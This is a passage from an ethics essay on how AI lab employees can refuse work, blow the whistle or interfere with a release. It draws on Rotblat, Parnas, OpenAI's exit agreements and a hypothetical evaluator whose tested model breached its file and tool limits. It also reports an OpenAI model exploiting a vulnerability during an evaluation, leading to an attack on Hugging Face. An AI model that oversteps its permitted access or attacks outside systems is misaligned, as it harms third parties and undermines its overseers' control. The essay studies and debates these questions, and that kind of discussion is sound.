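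Security officers first produced a file that accused him of spying. He showed that its contents were false, and they let him go on condition that he told nobody his reason. He later told The New York Review of Books that they had threatened to arrest him if he revealed it. He agreed to pretend that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. In conversations before and long after he left, he learned why others had stayed. Many wanted to see whether the physics would work, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

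Rotblat's account of his departure may be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists on the project, and it suited the head of the British team to remove members who weren't British. Brown also points out that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people bound for Britain's atomic programme. Wellerstein still considers Rotblat's convictions obvious and deep. He adds that the story seems to have become public only in 1985, when Rotblat wrote about it, so for some forty years Rotblat's example could have influenced only people who knew him.

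David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US military for more than a decade, resigned in June 1985 from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He submitted eight short essays with his letter and later published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for the system. The software would have to tell missiles from decoys whose features the designers couldn't know in advance, and it would run on a network that an attacker might damage unpredictably. Engineers could never test it under realistic conditions, and they would have no time to fix it during a war. He stressed that his argument did not rest on politics or on an objection to weapons.

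Other experts disagreed with Parnas. The panel he had left concluded in Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) that the software could be built with technology that engineers could develop in the next several years. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in a draft, SAILDART's *Statement on SDI* (1985), that software reliability had no such inherent limit. Parnas took his case to a Congressional committee in December 1985, according to Gordon's *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985) in the New York Times.

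### Technical and moral reasons

Parnas questioned whether missile defence would work, so his opponents could answer him without sharing his values. A general who supported missile defence still had to care about that, and a computer scientist could show that one of the eight essays was mistaken. Wiener's objection to guided missiles was moral, so evidence that they worked well would not have changed his mind.

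But a technical judgement is not enough to justify refusing, since many people keep working on projects they expect to fail. Parnas also believed that a professional must solve the real problem and not merely please his superiors, one of three rules that appear in Stanford University's *Obligations*. He thought the programme misled the public and did not want to be part of it. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he recalled scientists who privately shared his technical judgement but not his moral one, and who told him that the project was good for their laboratories.

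Moral refusals usually contain factual claims. Wiener's refusal depended on a prediction that guided missiles would only ever kill civilians indiscriminately. In the 1987 interview, Parnas said that he would welcome weapons precise enough to hit armed forces without harming others, and such a missile would have undermined Wiener's main argument. Rotblat agreed to work on the atomic bomb only because he feared Germany was building one, and he left when he learned that it had given up.

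The evaluator's position also combines a technical finding, the six breaches, with a moral judgement that users shouldn't bear that risk without better evidence. Her manager can accept the finding and still reject the judgement. She should say which of the two they disagree about, because more tests can settle only the technical question.

### Conditions on people who object

Armies and hospitals have long dealt with people who refuse part of the job, and they attach conditions to refusal. The US military requires conscientious objectors to have a "firm, fixed, and sincere" objection to war in any form. Applicants see a chaplain, a mental health professional and an investigating officer. While they wait, they keep serving, in duties that conflict with their beliefs as little as practicable. Those who object only to fighting can stay on in a noncombatant role, but an objection to one particular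 war does not qualify. In Britain, the law lets a doctor refuse to take part in an abortion, except when necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects objectors to make sure patients know they can see someone else.

An AI company has little need to test an objector's sincerity as the military does. Soldiers may have a reason to fake an objection, because an exemption can keep them out of danger, but few engineers gain anything by pretending to worry about a model. The company should accept an objection if the employee gives a short written reason and is willing to take equally demanding work. The military's rule against selective objection makes no sense here, because someone who opposed every AI system would be unlikely to have taken the job.

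A company can fairly ask its staff for notice of their objections, provided it gives them the information they need to object. An engineer who learns who the customer is in the ninth week could not have objected to that customer in the first week.

The rule against abandoning people at risk applies differently in an AI company than in medicine. A doctor who refuses to treat a patient withholds care the patient needs, but a pretraining engineer who stops work abandons nobody, because the people at risk are the ones she hopes to protect by stopping. The rule does apply to staff who are monitoring a live system for misuse or containing an incident. They should finish or hand over their work before they stop, as a surgeon would.

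Giving something up helps to show that an objector is serious. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But losing an interesting project is enough to show sincerity, and a company shouldn't add penalties as a further test, because it would then hear mostly from people who could bear them.

Alternative duties are easy to arrange in a company with many products and hard where nearly everyone's work goes into one model. At the second kind of company, a security engineer who objects to a military contract still protects the model that the military uses. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar problem in 2014, when two Glasgow midwives refused to supervise colleagues who were helping with abortions. It ruled that the legal right to refuse covered taking part directly, but not supervising and supporting staff. An AI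 company could likewise let people decline tasks specific to a project, such as adapting the model for a customer or approving its release, while expecting them to keep doing general maintenance.

With that limit, a company should probably let staff decline particular projects. It would keep people who might otherwise resign, and it would learn which projects worry them. A company needs more than one person able to do each critical task anyway, so one engineer's refusal need not hold up a launch. The more serious risk is that careful people would leave the most dangerous projects to colleagues who worry least. The company could reduce this risk by recording each refusal and its reason in the release file, requiring an equally qualified replacement, and reporting the number of refusals to the board. If four of its six evaluators declined to approve the same model, the directors ought to know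 before the launch.

### What the professional codes ask

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) gives the clearest instructions. Under its code, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If an employer insists that she sign plans that do not meet engineering standards, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. She should also warn an employer when she thinks a project will not succeed, as Parnas did.

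The codes of the two bodies closest to computing are less specific. Members of the IEEE, the largest society of electrical and electronics engineers, agree to hold public safety paramount and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. Its code sets out no steps for someone whose manager disagrees. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), members should report signs of risk, and whistleblowing "may be necessary" if leaders do nothing. Members should first assess the situation carefully, because mistaken reports can do harm. Neither code requires anyone to refuse or resign. Under an outdated ACM code, which the Stanford page reproduces, members were to accept only reasonable assignments and not to neglect those they had accepted.

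None of these codes has much force in an AI laboratory. Few AI researchers are licensed engineers, and nobody needs ACM membership to train a model. The NSPE's duty to withdraw also depends on agreed engineering standards, which AI developers don't have for breach rates. The evaluator's best support comes from the code for software engineers that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly adopted in the late 1990s. It requires engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. The evaluator won't have grounds for that belief until someone replays the six breaches with the safeguards on.

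### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, worked his last day there on 9 February 2026. He published his letter to colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He was proud of his work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation that constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. After leaving, he hoped to write and perhaps study poetry.

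In his letter, Sharma identifies no dangerous model, failed test or decision that he thought wrong, and he thanks his colleagues warmly. He says in a footnote that he wrote about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one of them on transparency and accountability, but that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. Those documents may contain something specific, but the letter expresses only a general fear about the world and a mild complaint about the company. Readers who took it as evidence that a particular Anthropic system was unsafe went beyond what he wrote.

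Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned on the same Monday, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week. Hitzig gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also ran as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She did not consider advertising unethical, and she expected the first version to follow OpenAI's promises to label ads clearly and keep them out of answers. She feared that later versions would not, because the revenue would give OpenAI a strong incentive to override its own rules. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and advertisers could use that record to manipulate them.

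Most of this is a dispute about business strategy and the control of personal data. The part closest to safety is her warning that OpenAI may already be making ChatGPT more flattering to increase daily use, which could leave some users dependent on it. She relies on published reports for this and offers no test results of her own. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* fairly contrasts her concrete warning with Sharma's vague one. People can check her forecast in a few years by looking at what the advertisements do. She also proposed remedies, including an independent board with binding authority over the use of conversational data.

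Neither text gives outsiders anything like Parnas's essays, which other computer scientists could critique claim by claim. Parnas used general knowledge of software to write about a system that nobody had built, so he had few secrets to keep. Someone who tests unreleased models usually learns the most important facts under a confidentiality agreement, which makes it hard to disclose them in a public resignation letter.

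### The charge of keeping one's hands clean

Critics of refusal say that it protects only the refuser's conscience. Within months of Wiener's refusal, Fenwick (1947) wrote in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, that the refusal was honourable but of limited use. The older chemist makes a harsher version of this criticism when he argues that the man who takes the job in George's place will make more weapons.

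In a later essay, Williams considered whether refusing is what he called moral self-indulgence, and said it depends on what the refuser is thinking about. An engineer who won't build a system because it would harm patients is thinking about the patients. The criticism applies only to an engineer who mainly wants to be the sort of person who refuses, because she is thinking about herself. People who stay can be self-indulgent too, if they enjoy thinking of themselves as the responsible ones.

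This answer clears the refuser of bad motives, but the patients may be no better off. Parnas, who said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, still agreed with Einstein that refusing weapons work could sometimes hand the world to its worst enemies. Lepora and Goodin also accept that helping a wrongdoer can be the right choice overall. They discuss the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where leaders of the genocide controlled much of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew late that year because its work was strengthening the killers, while other sections stayed longer because the refugees needed doctors.

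The charge is therefore stronger against people in some roles than in others. A safeguards engineer who quits may leave users with weaker safeguards, so she needs a better reason than discomfort. A pretraining engineer rarely makes anyone safer by staying, so the charge against her is weak unless her replacement would be more reckless. How often companies can replace such people is an empirical question.

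People who refuse the work can also act in other ways. Rotblat's departure did not visibly slow the bomb, and he kept his reason for leaving to himself. But he moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy, and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

### What the evaluator should refuse

The evaluator should refuse to sign a report that calls the safeguards adequate, but keep running the tests. She should first offer to sign a report stating that the model broke its rules in 6 of 200 runs and that nobody has yet measured how many such breaches the safeguards catch. If her manager still wants her to write that the safeguards are adequate, she should decline in writing the same day, so that he has time to find someone else, and ask that whoever signs read her logs first.

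She shouldn't resign over this release alone. Her replays may still show that her manager was right, and she is well placed to notice if he was wrong. She would have good reason to leave if the company tells customers that her tests cleared the model, or if it keeps asking for her approval and ignoring her results, so that her job is mainly to make releases look checked. The note she left with her friend should cover both cases.

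If she resigns, she gives notice, finishes or hands over any running test, and shows a colleague how to reproduce the six breaches. She takes no documents, and her lawyer reads the exit papers before she signs them. She sends the board's safety committee the full finding, including the numbers and what evidence would change her mind, and leaves out any complaints about strategy or pay. Her public statement can be two sentences long. She can also continue the same work elsewhere. Hawley (2026) reports in *A 'World in Peril'* that Sharma's colleague Dylan Scandinaro moved to OpenAI to become its Head of Preparedness in the same month that Sharma left Anthropic.

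## Warning people outside the company

The evaluator can keep her name off the safety report by refusing to sign it, but customers won't learn about the six breaches unless someone takes that information outside the company. Philosophers usually call this whistleblowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* defines it as an insider going around the normal chain of command to pass on non-public information about illegal or immoral activity, in the hope of stopping it. Most writers assume that a whistleblower needs a justification, because employees owe their employer some loyalty or have at least promised to keep its secrets. Richard De George and Michael Davis offer two of the best-known justifications, and they disagree about who has to speak.

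### De George's conditions

De George was writing about engineers at Ford, whose Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, could catch fire when hit from behind. In a passage that *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces, he says engineers may go public about a product's safety on three conditions: the product will do serious harm, they have told their superiors, and, without getting a satisfactory response, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

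Going public becomes a duty only if two further conditions are met. The engineer must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable personal sacrifice. Whistleblowers often suffer for speaking out. After Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator, the company's lawyers pursued him and his family, who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars as a result. De George thinks an employee may keep quiet if nobody is likely to listen.

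TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, part of a course for engineers, is less strict about the internal steps. An employee need take only as many as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. This helps if her company will release a model in ten days, since the board may not meet before then. She also doesn't need to possess the evidence if it is "accessible" to her, so she can tell an investigator which logs to request without taking them.

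### Davis on complicity

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory doesn't fit what people know about whistleblowers. They usually sacrifice far more than is reasonable, often reveal fraud or other wrongs that injure nobody physically, and seldom prevent the harm. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission on the disaster after the seven astronauts had died.

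Davis, quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, thinks the duty should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his theory, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. She has this duty even if she is unlikely to succeed. By this reasoning, Boisjoly had to testify candidly because his own work would have helped to mislead the commission if he had kept quiet while his employer gave a misleading account.

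Defenders of De George reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. De George's theory specifies when silence would be wrong, and someone who gives up a career to speak may be doing more than her duty. Boisjoly's testimony came too late for Challenger, but it could still help prevent the next accident. Another difficulty for Davis is that his theory covers only current insiders, so it excludes Jeffrey Wigand, the former tobacco executive whom most people regard as a model whistleblower.

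On a newer view, disclosure is part of the job. As Jing describes it in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue that one person's wrongdoing stops an organisation from working properly, and that the others should report it so the organisation can correct itself. Jing objects that their argument suits organisations that are already open and mostly behave well. The argument fits the nuclear regulator's dissent procedure better than it fits a company whose leaders have heard the complaint and decided to ignore it.

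### When the danger is grave, uncertain and legal

Neither De George nor Davis requires anyone to have broken the law. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition by Peter Jubb that also covers wrongdoing that is only "suspected or anticipated". Uncertainty is a bigger problem, because De George requires that the harm will happen and that disclosure will probably prevent it.

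Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a new model will help someone kill 1,000 people, and a one in ten chance that a report to a regulator would prevent it. By her estimates, the report would save five lives on average. If the only consequence for her is an awkward month at work, she surely ought to send it. But under De George's conditions she has no duty to do so, because the harm is unlikely and the report will probably fail.

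But both chances are her own guesses. If she had guessed a million deaths, the same calculation would have justified almost any leak, even if the probability were tiny. De George's demand for evidence protects well against this, provided it means evidence of the risk rather than of the harm itself. She should be able to convince an impartial observer that the risk is too high to run without further checks. She can do that with a repeatable test, but rarely with only a general fear of AI.

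Davis's theory handles uncertainty better in one respect, because taking a reckless risk with other people is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. But the evaluator and her manager disagree about whether releasing the model is reckless. Davis also makes the duty depend on her being right, which she can't know in advance. His theory gives a clear answer mainly when the company misdescribes her work. If the company tells customers that her tests cleared the model, her work helps deceive them, whatever the true failure rate is.

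### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a release containing a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which they also had to promise not to mention. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could turn that equity into cash.

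Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on 17 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents, bearing his signature, that allowed the company to take back vested equity. Within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement agreements except where the company had made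 the same promise in return. Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have counted on that when he refused.

Publicity worked quickly here because the dispute was about a contract. A reporter could read the clause and ask a lawyer what it meant, and OpenAI could fix the problem without delaying a product. The evaluator's transcripts would be harder for a journalist to check, and fixing the problem they show would delay a product.

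### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws cover illegal conduct and much of what they feared was still legal.

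They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
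4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, which is close to De George's order of steps. The fourth principle is difficult because the employee and the company will often disagree about whether the other processes have failed. A company that accepted this principle would be promising to tolerate leaks it thinks are unjustified.

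OpenAI had already dropped the threat to equity. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns that October, but its own Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, so staff still lack the independent process that the signatories wanted. In summer 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

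It is harder to tell whether staff can now speak safely. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation, but other staff notice it anyway. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to protect warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. Koch has an interest in this proposal as the founder of AIWI, which campaigns for such protection.

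### Choosing whom to tell

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), an insider can report internally, to a supervisory authority, or to the public through the media, and going to the media raises the most ethical questions. Insiders in AI have other options too, and the options differ mostly in what the recipient can check.

| Recipient | What it can verify | What it can do | What may leak |
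|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Documents and testimony, if the law lets it demand them; often not the model itself | Investigate, fine or sue; seldom delay a release | Little at first, more if the case reaches court |
| Legislator | Documents and sworn testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena | Hold hearings, press agencies, change the law | A good deal, since staff talk and hearings are often public |
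| Outside auditor or embedded evaluator | The test itself, if the company gives access | Advise the company; publish if the contract allows | Very little, possibly including the warning |
| Journalist | Documents and second sources, rarely the model | Publish and cause embarrassment | Whatever goes into print, and clues to the source |
| The public | Nothing before release; afterwards, whatever users can reproduce | Stop using the product, complain, press politicians | Everything, permanently |

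A regulator is the best recipient when it has power over the activity and employs people who understand it. In the Theranos case, Shultz's colleague Erika Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and its inspectors found serious failings. No US agency has comparable experience of inspecting AI models. Reporting to an authority can also achieve nothing. Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits* recounts how a therapist in Berkeley told the police in 1969 that a patient was threatening to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The police questioned the man and released him, and he later killed her.

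Legislators are slower but can force reluctant institutions to answer. After American soldiers killed more than 500 Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in 1968, the army reported a successful battle. It began a prosecution after members of Congress heard about the killings and demanded action. The public understood the scale of the killings only when a former army photographer let newspapers print his pictures. Legislators would suit someone worried about a general practice, such as companies keeping dangerous models for internal use, but they are a poor choice for someone trying to stop a single release next week.

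An outside auditor can rerun the test with the safeguards on, which is what the evaluator most wants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats legal protection for outside auditors as a complement to whistleblower protection, since both bring out facts that developers haven't published. But an auditor usually depends on the company for access and may have agreed to keep the results secret. An evaluator embedded full-time in the company, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, would see more but would still need the right to tell someone outside it.

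Insiders can also warn more than one recipient. Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of internal documents, gave them to the securities regulator, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. She filed a legal complaint with the regulator, and the newspaper's coverage drew public attention. Her documents described the company's research on its users. A comparable set from an AI laboratory could include instructions for getting round a model's restrictions, so copying it would be much more dangerous.

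### How support bodies advise insiders

The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* points out that De George's conditions assume someone with the moral courage to act on them. Support bodies try to reduce how much courage a whistleblower needs. They usually advise seeing an independent lawyer before telling anyone, using a personal device, keeping a dated record of events, and copying no company documents without legal advice.

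AIWI's Third Opinion, the service that puts insiders' questions to independent experts, is for people who are not yet sure they have anything to report. The evaluator could use it to check how many replays she should ask for, and a statistician could answer without knowing the company or the model. If she learned from the answer that the manager already had enough evidence, she would have avoided a false alarm without harming anyone.

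Psst, another non-profit, lets technology workers leave their concerns in an encrypted online safe. Its legal team looks for other deposits about the same problem, so several people can come forward together. This spreads the risk, but it is slow, and it helps little when only a dozen people have seen the test.

### The case against going outside

Confidentiality deserves weight even when no law enforces it. Under the rule in the Minnesota State textbook, a professional may break a confidence if the threat is major, credible, clear and so imminent that there is hardly time to try anything else. The threat the evaluator found is credible and, with the release ten days away, fairly imminent, but it isn't clear, because nobody knows how many breaches the safeguards catch. However, the textbook's rule protects clients who reveal private matters to get help, and it gives organisations a weaker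 claim to secrecy than individuals. A company's claim is weaker still when it wants to hide a bad test result.

Trade secrets are a better reason for silence. A description of how a company trained its model could help a rival build a similar one sooner, perhaps with worse safeguards. Some transcripts are also too dangerous to share. Insiders can usually avoid both problems by reporting the failure rate and the company's response while leaving out the training method and the dangerous transcripts. A journalist will find such a report harder to check, which is one more reason to prefer a recipient who can demand the omitted details in private.

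The most serious harm is to colleagues. If managers expect safety staff to go to the newspapers, they will invite fewer of them to meetings, restrict test results to smaller groups and put less in writing. The next evaluator might then never see the six breaches. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. OpenAI still let an outside group investigate a serious incident in 2026, two years after its exit agreements leaked. Managers can also do a lot to prevent leaks by answering complaints. Still, an employee who goes outside the company over a minor dispute reduces the trust that colleagues may need when a major one arises.

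### Breaking confidence after the Hugging Face attack

Whether to warn people outside the company became a pressing question after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the attack began when an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and published a report in August. Readers argued online about material they believed METR had seen but agreed to keep confidential, and about what OpenAI had never shown METR.

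One participant proposed lobbying Congress to subpoena METR, since a subpoena would override its confidentiality agreement. Another called this dishonest to OpenAI, which had given METR access on the understanding that METR would keep its word. This critic added that the attack was only one of many occasions on which people could talk themselves into breaking agreements to save the world. The first participant replied that the public had a right to know, and that METR's promise did not bind outsiders, who had promised OpenAI nothing.

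That reply is right that outsiders may ask Congress for whatever they like. But companies will let in fewer evaluators if the evaluators' notes always end up in a hearing. Congress could mostly avoid this by demanding the records from OpenAI first, an option raised in the same argument, and turning to METR only if OpenAI's answers were incomplete or untrustworthy.

Keeping the details confidential also made the scenario easier to dismiss. According to one commentator, a researcher who knew some of the details had earlier told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a toned-down version, presented as fiction. The story sounded outlandish, and Patel later conceded that he had been wrong to dismiss it. The researcher kept the confidence, so listeners had no reason to take the story more seriously than any other fiction.

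### Serving staff who say what they think

Employees can also tell the public what they believe without revealing anything confidential. In a 2025 online debate, a campaigner for a halt to superintelligence research urged people at AI companies to say so openly if they thought the world would be better off with everyone stopping, including their own employer. He argued that policymakers were unsure whether the danger was real, and that the silence of the people closest to it added to their doubt. He thought that even 12 respected employees of one company speaking out could make it easier for others to do the same.

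A safety researcher at Google DeepMind disagreed. The researcher thought a ban was politically unlikely and that a few more voices would add little when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, was already giving the same warning. The researcher also doubted that even 50 employees, out of thousands, would speak up. Companies often insist on editing podcast interviews, and people who embarrass them lose permission to give more. The researcher preferred to write memos to colleagues, and said audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

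Most audiences probably don't make that allowance. Someone who hears a cheerful hour-long talk on safety techniques will reasonably conclude that the speaker thinks the situation is under control. The campaigner went further and argued that a researcher who must hide such a belief to keep a job should consider leaving and saying why.

Several employees stated their views in the same debate, and those views differed widely. One, at Anthropic, called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a moratorium of several decades would be an improvement. Another, at OpenAI, felt good about making its models more capable and opposed a pause, but would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. The Anthropic employee had found that people faced little social penalty for saying such things inside the company, but doubted that this was true elsewhere.

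Staff who hold these opinions should generally state them, since doing so breaks no promise and lets outsiders know that insiders disagree. But a handful of volunteers can't show how common each opinion is. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, with published results, would be a much better measure and would expose nobody. Neither public statements nor a survey would help the evaluator much, because her concern is about one model's failure rate and she can't explain it in public without revealing a test result.

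### Whom the evaluator should tell

She has good reason to go outside the company if it tells customers that her tests cleared the model. She first asks the company in writing to correct the claim within a few days. If it doesn't, Davis's theory gives her a duty to speak, because customers believe something false on the basis of her work.

If the company makes no such claim but releases the model and refuses to replay the breaches, De George's conditions are the better guide. She has used the internal channels, and her logs would convince an impartial observer that the breaches are real and that nobody has measured the safeguards. The harm would be serious if the model deleted patients' records, but minor if it only opened a file it didn't need. She should report outside the company only if she can describe a serious harm that could plausibly follow from the breaches she saw.

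Her lawyer checks which authority has power over the company and whether the law would protect her. California, for example, protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues define as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Her six breaches may fall well short of that. If the lawyer finds a suitable route, she sends one page with the test conditions, the result, the manager's answer and a list of the records to request. She leaves out the transcripts and any opinion about the company's motives.

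She doesn't go to a journalist at this stage. A newspaper couldn't rerun her tests, and the figure of 6 in 200 would identify her to everyone who had seen the report. Once the model is on sale, outside researchers can test for themselves whether it stays within limits on files and tools. If they find breaches that the safeguards missed, they can publish them without her help.

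## Interfering without authorisation

So far, the evaluator has left other people to decide whether the model goes on sale. Someone who expected the model to kill thousands might find that intolerable and think about stopping it herself. An employee interferes openly if she halts a system without permission and immediately tells everyone. She interferes covertly if she secretly damages a system or its data, falsifies a result, or does deliberately poor work while pretending to do her best. Colleagues who disagree with an open halt can argue with her and restart the system. If she hides the damage, they go on relying on a system that no longer works as they think it does.

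### Defence of others

Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks a person may harm an attacker to save the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two justifications for harming people to protect others. The first is that the attacker is liable, meaning he has no right against being harmed in those circumstances. The second is the lesser-evil justification, which covers harm to people who still have that right. For example, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The good must greatly exceed the harm, and many people think those harmed have a claim to compensation.

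If a bystander may kill an attacker to save one life, it seems odd to forbid an engineer from saving thousands at the cost of a few weeks of her company's revenue. Some philosophers go further and argue that people have a duty to defend others when doing so requires little sacrifice.

The argument is strongest against managers who know that a model will probably kill people and release it anyway. A manager who reasonably believes that the safeguards work is more like a driver who loses control of her car through no fault of her own. Philosophers disagree about whether a pedestrian may kill such a driver to save himself. Kimberly Ferzan thinks that only blameworthy people are liable to defensive harm. Jeff McMahan thinks the driver is liable because she chose an activity she knew to be risky, and by that standard most managers at AI companies would be liable too.

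But interference also harms colleagues who lose their work and customers who rely on the system. They are not liable on either view, so the engineer needs the lesser-evil justification for harming them, and she could hardly afford to compensate them.

The employee may also be wrong. In one of McMahan's cases, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell because his car has broken down, she aims a shotgun at him. She isn't to blame for the mistake, but McMahan thinks the twin may kill her to save himself. An employee who damages a safe model because of misleading evidence is in a similar position, and her company may stop her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that most of this debate concerns what people may do given the facts, and that work on how they should act under uncertainty is more recent. The theory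 is therefore least developed on the employee's main problem, not knowing how dangerous the model is.

Some philosophers add that nobody may defend people who validly refuse the help. In Jonathan Parry's version, benefits to those people don't count towards justifying the interference. Many customers would accept some risk to their own files in return for a better model, so an employee shouldn't count protecting those files as a reason to interfere. She may still count protecting strangers whom someone could kill with the model's help, since they haven't accepted that risk.

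### Delmas and Brownlee on covert acts

In *A Duty to Resist*, Candice Delmas argues that uncivil disobedience can be permissible and sometimes even required. She calls disobedience uncivil if it is covert, evasive, violent or offensive, and the acts she defends include sabotage and leaks of classified information. She disagrees with the common view, described in HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021), that liberal societies can tolerate disobedience only if it is civil, meaning at least public and nonviolent.

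Delmas takes several arguments that philosophers have traditionally used to defend a duty to obey the law and turns them into reasons to resist injustice. One starts from the Samaritan duty, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Duty to Resist* describes as a duty to help people in evident danger of severe harm when the risk to the helper isn't excessive. People who secretly helped slaves to escape in the nineteenth century evaded the law, and they would have failed if they had given notice of their plans.

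Brownlee has a wider idea of what counts as civil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a covert act can be civil disobedience if the person later takes responsibility for it, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. But she also thinks civil disobedience must aim to persuade people rather than coerce them. Sabotage meant to stop a project would not qualify, even if the saboteur confessed the next day. Delmas would call both acts uncivil and then ask whether each was justified. Their disagreement is partly about definitions, since an act can fall outside Brownlee's definition and still be right.

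Delmas's argument gives more support to an AI employee who interferes, though less than she might hope. People who sheltered a fugitive slave could see who was in danger and from whom, whereas the employee is usually predicting a harm that nobody has suffered yet. The danger is hardly "evident" if her own colleagues have read the same results and disagree. Delmas accepts that acting on principle is not enough to justify breaking the law. She also thinks that these cases are hard to judge, which is a reason to discuss them with others. An employee who sabotages a system in secret can't discuss her plan with the colleagues best placed to correct her.

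A related idea, rule departure, suits the evaluator better. An official departs from the rules when, for reasons of conscience, she deliberately doesn't carry out a duty of her office. This may serve the purpose of the office better than obedience would. An evaluator's purpose is to tell people truthfully how a model behaves. She serves that purpose when she withholds an approval she was ordered to give, but faking a failure would defeat it, even if the model really was dangerous.

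### Whether an employee could meet the conditions

Together, these theories suggest that interference is justified only if the harm is grave and imminent, no other channel works, the interference uses no more force than necessary and has a good chance of success, and the person who interferes is ready to answer for it.

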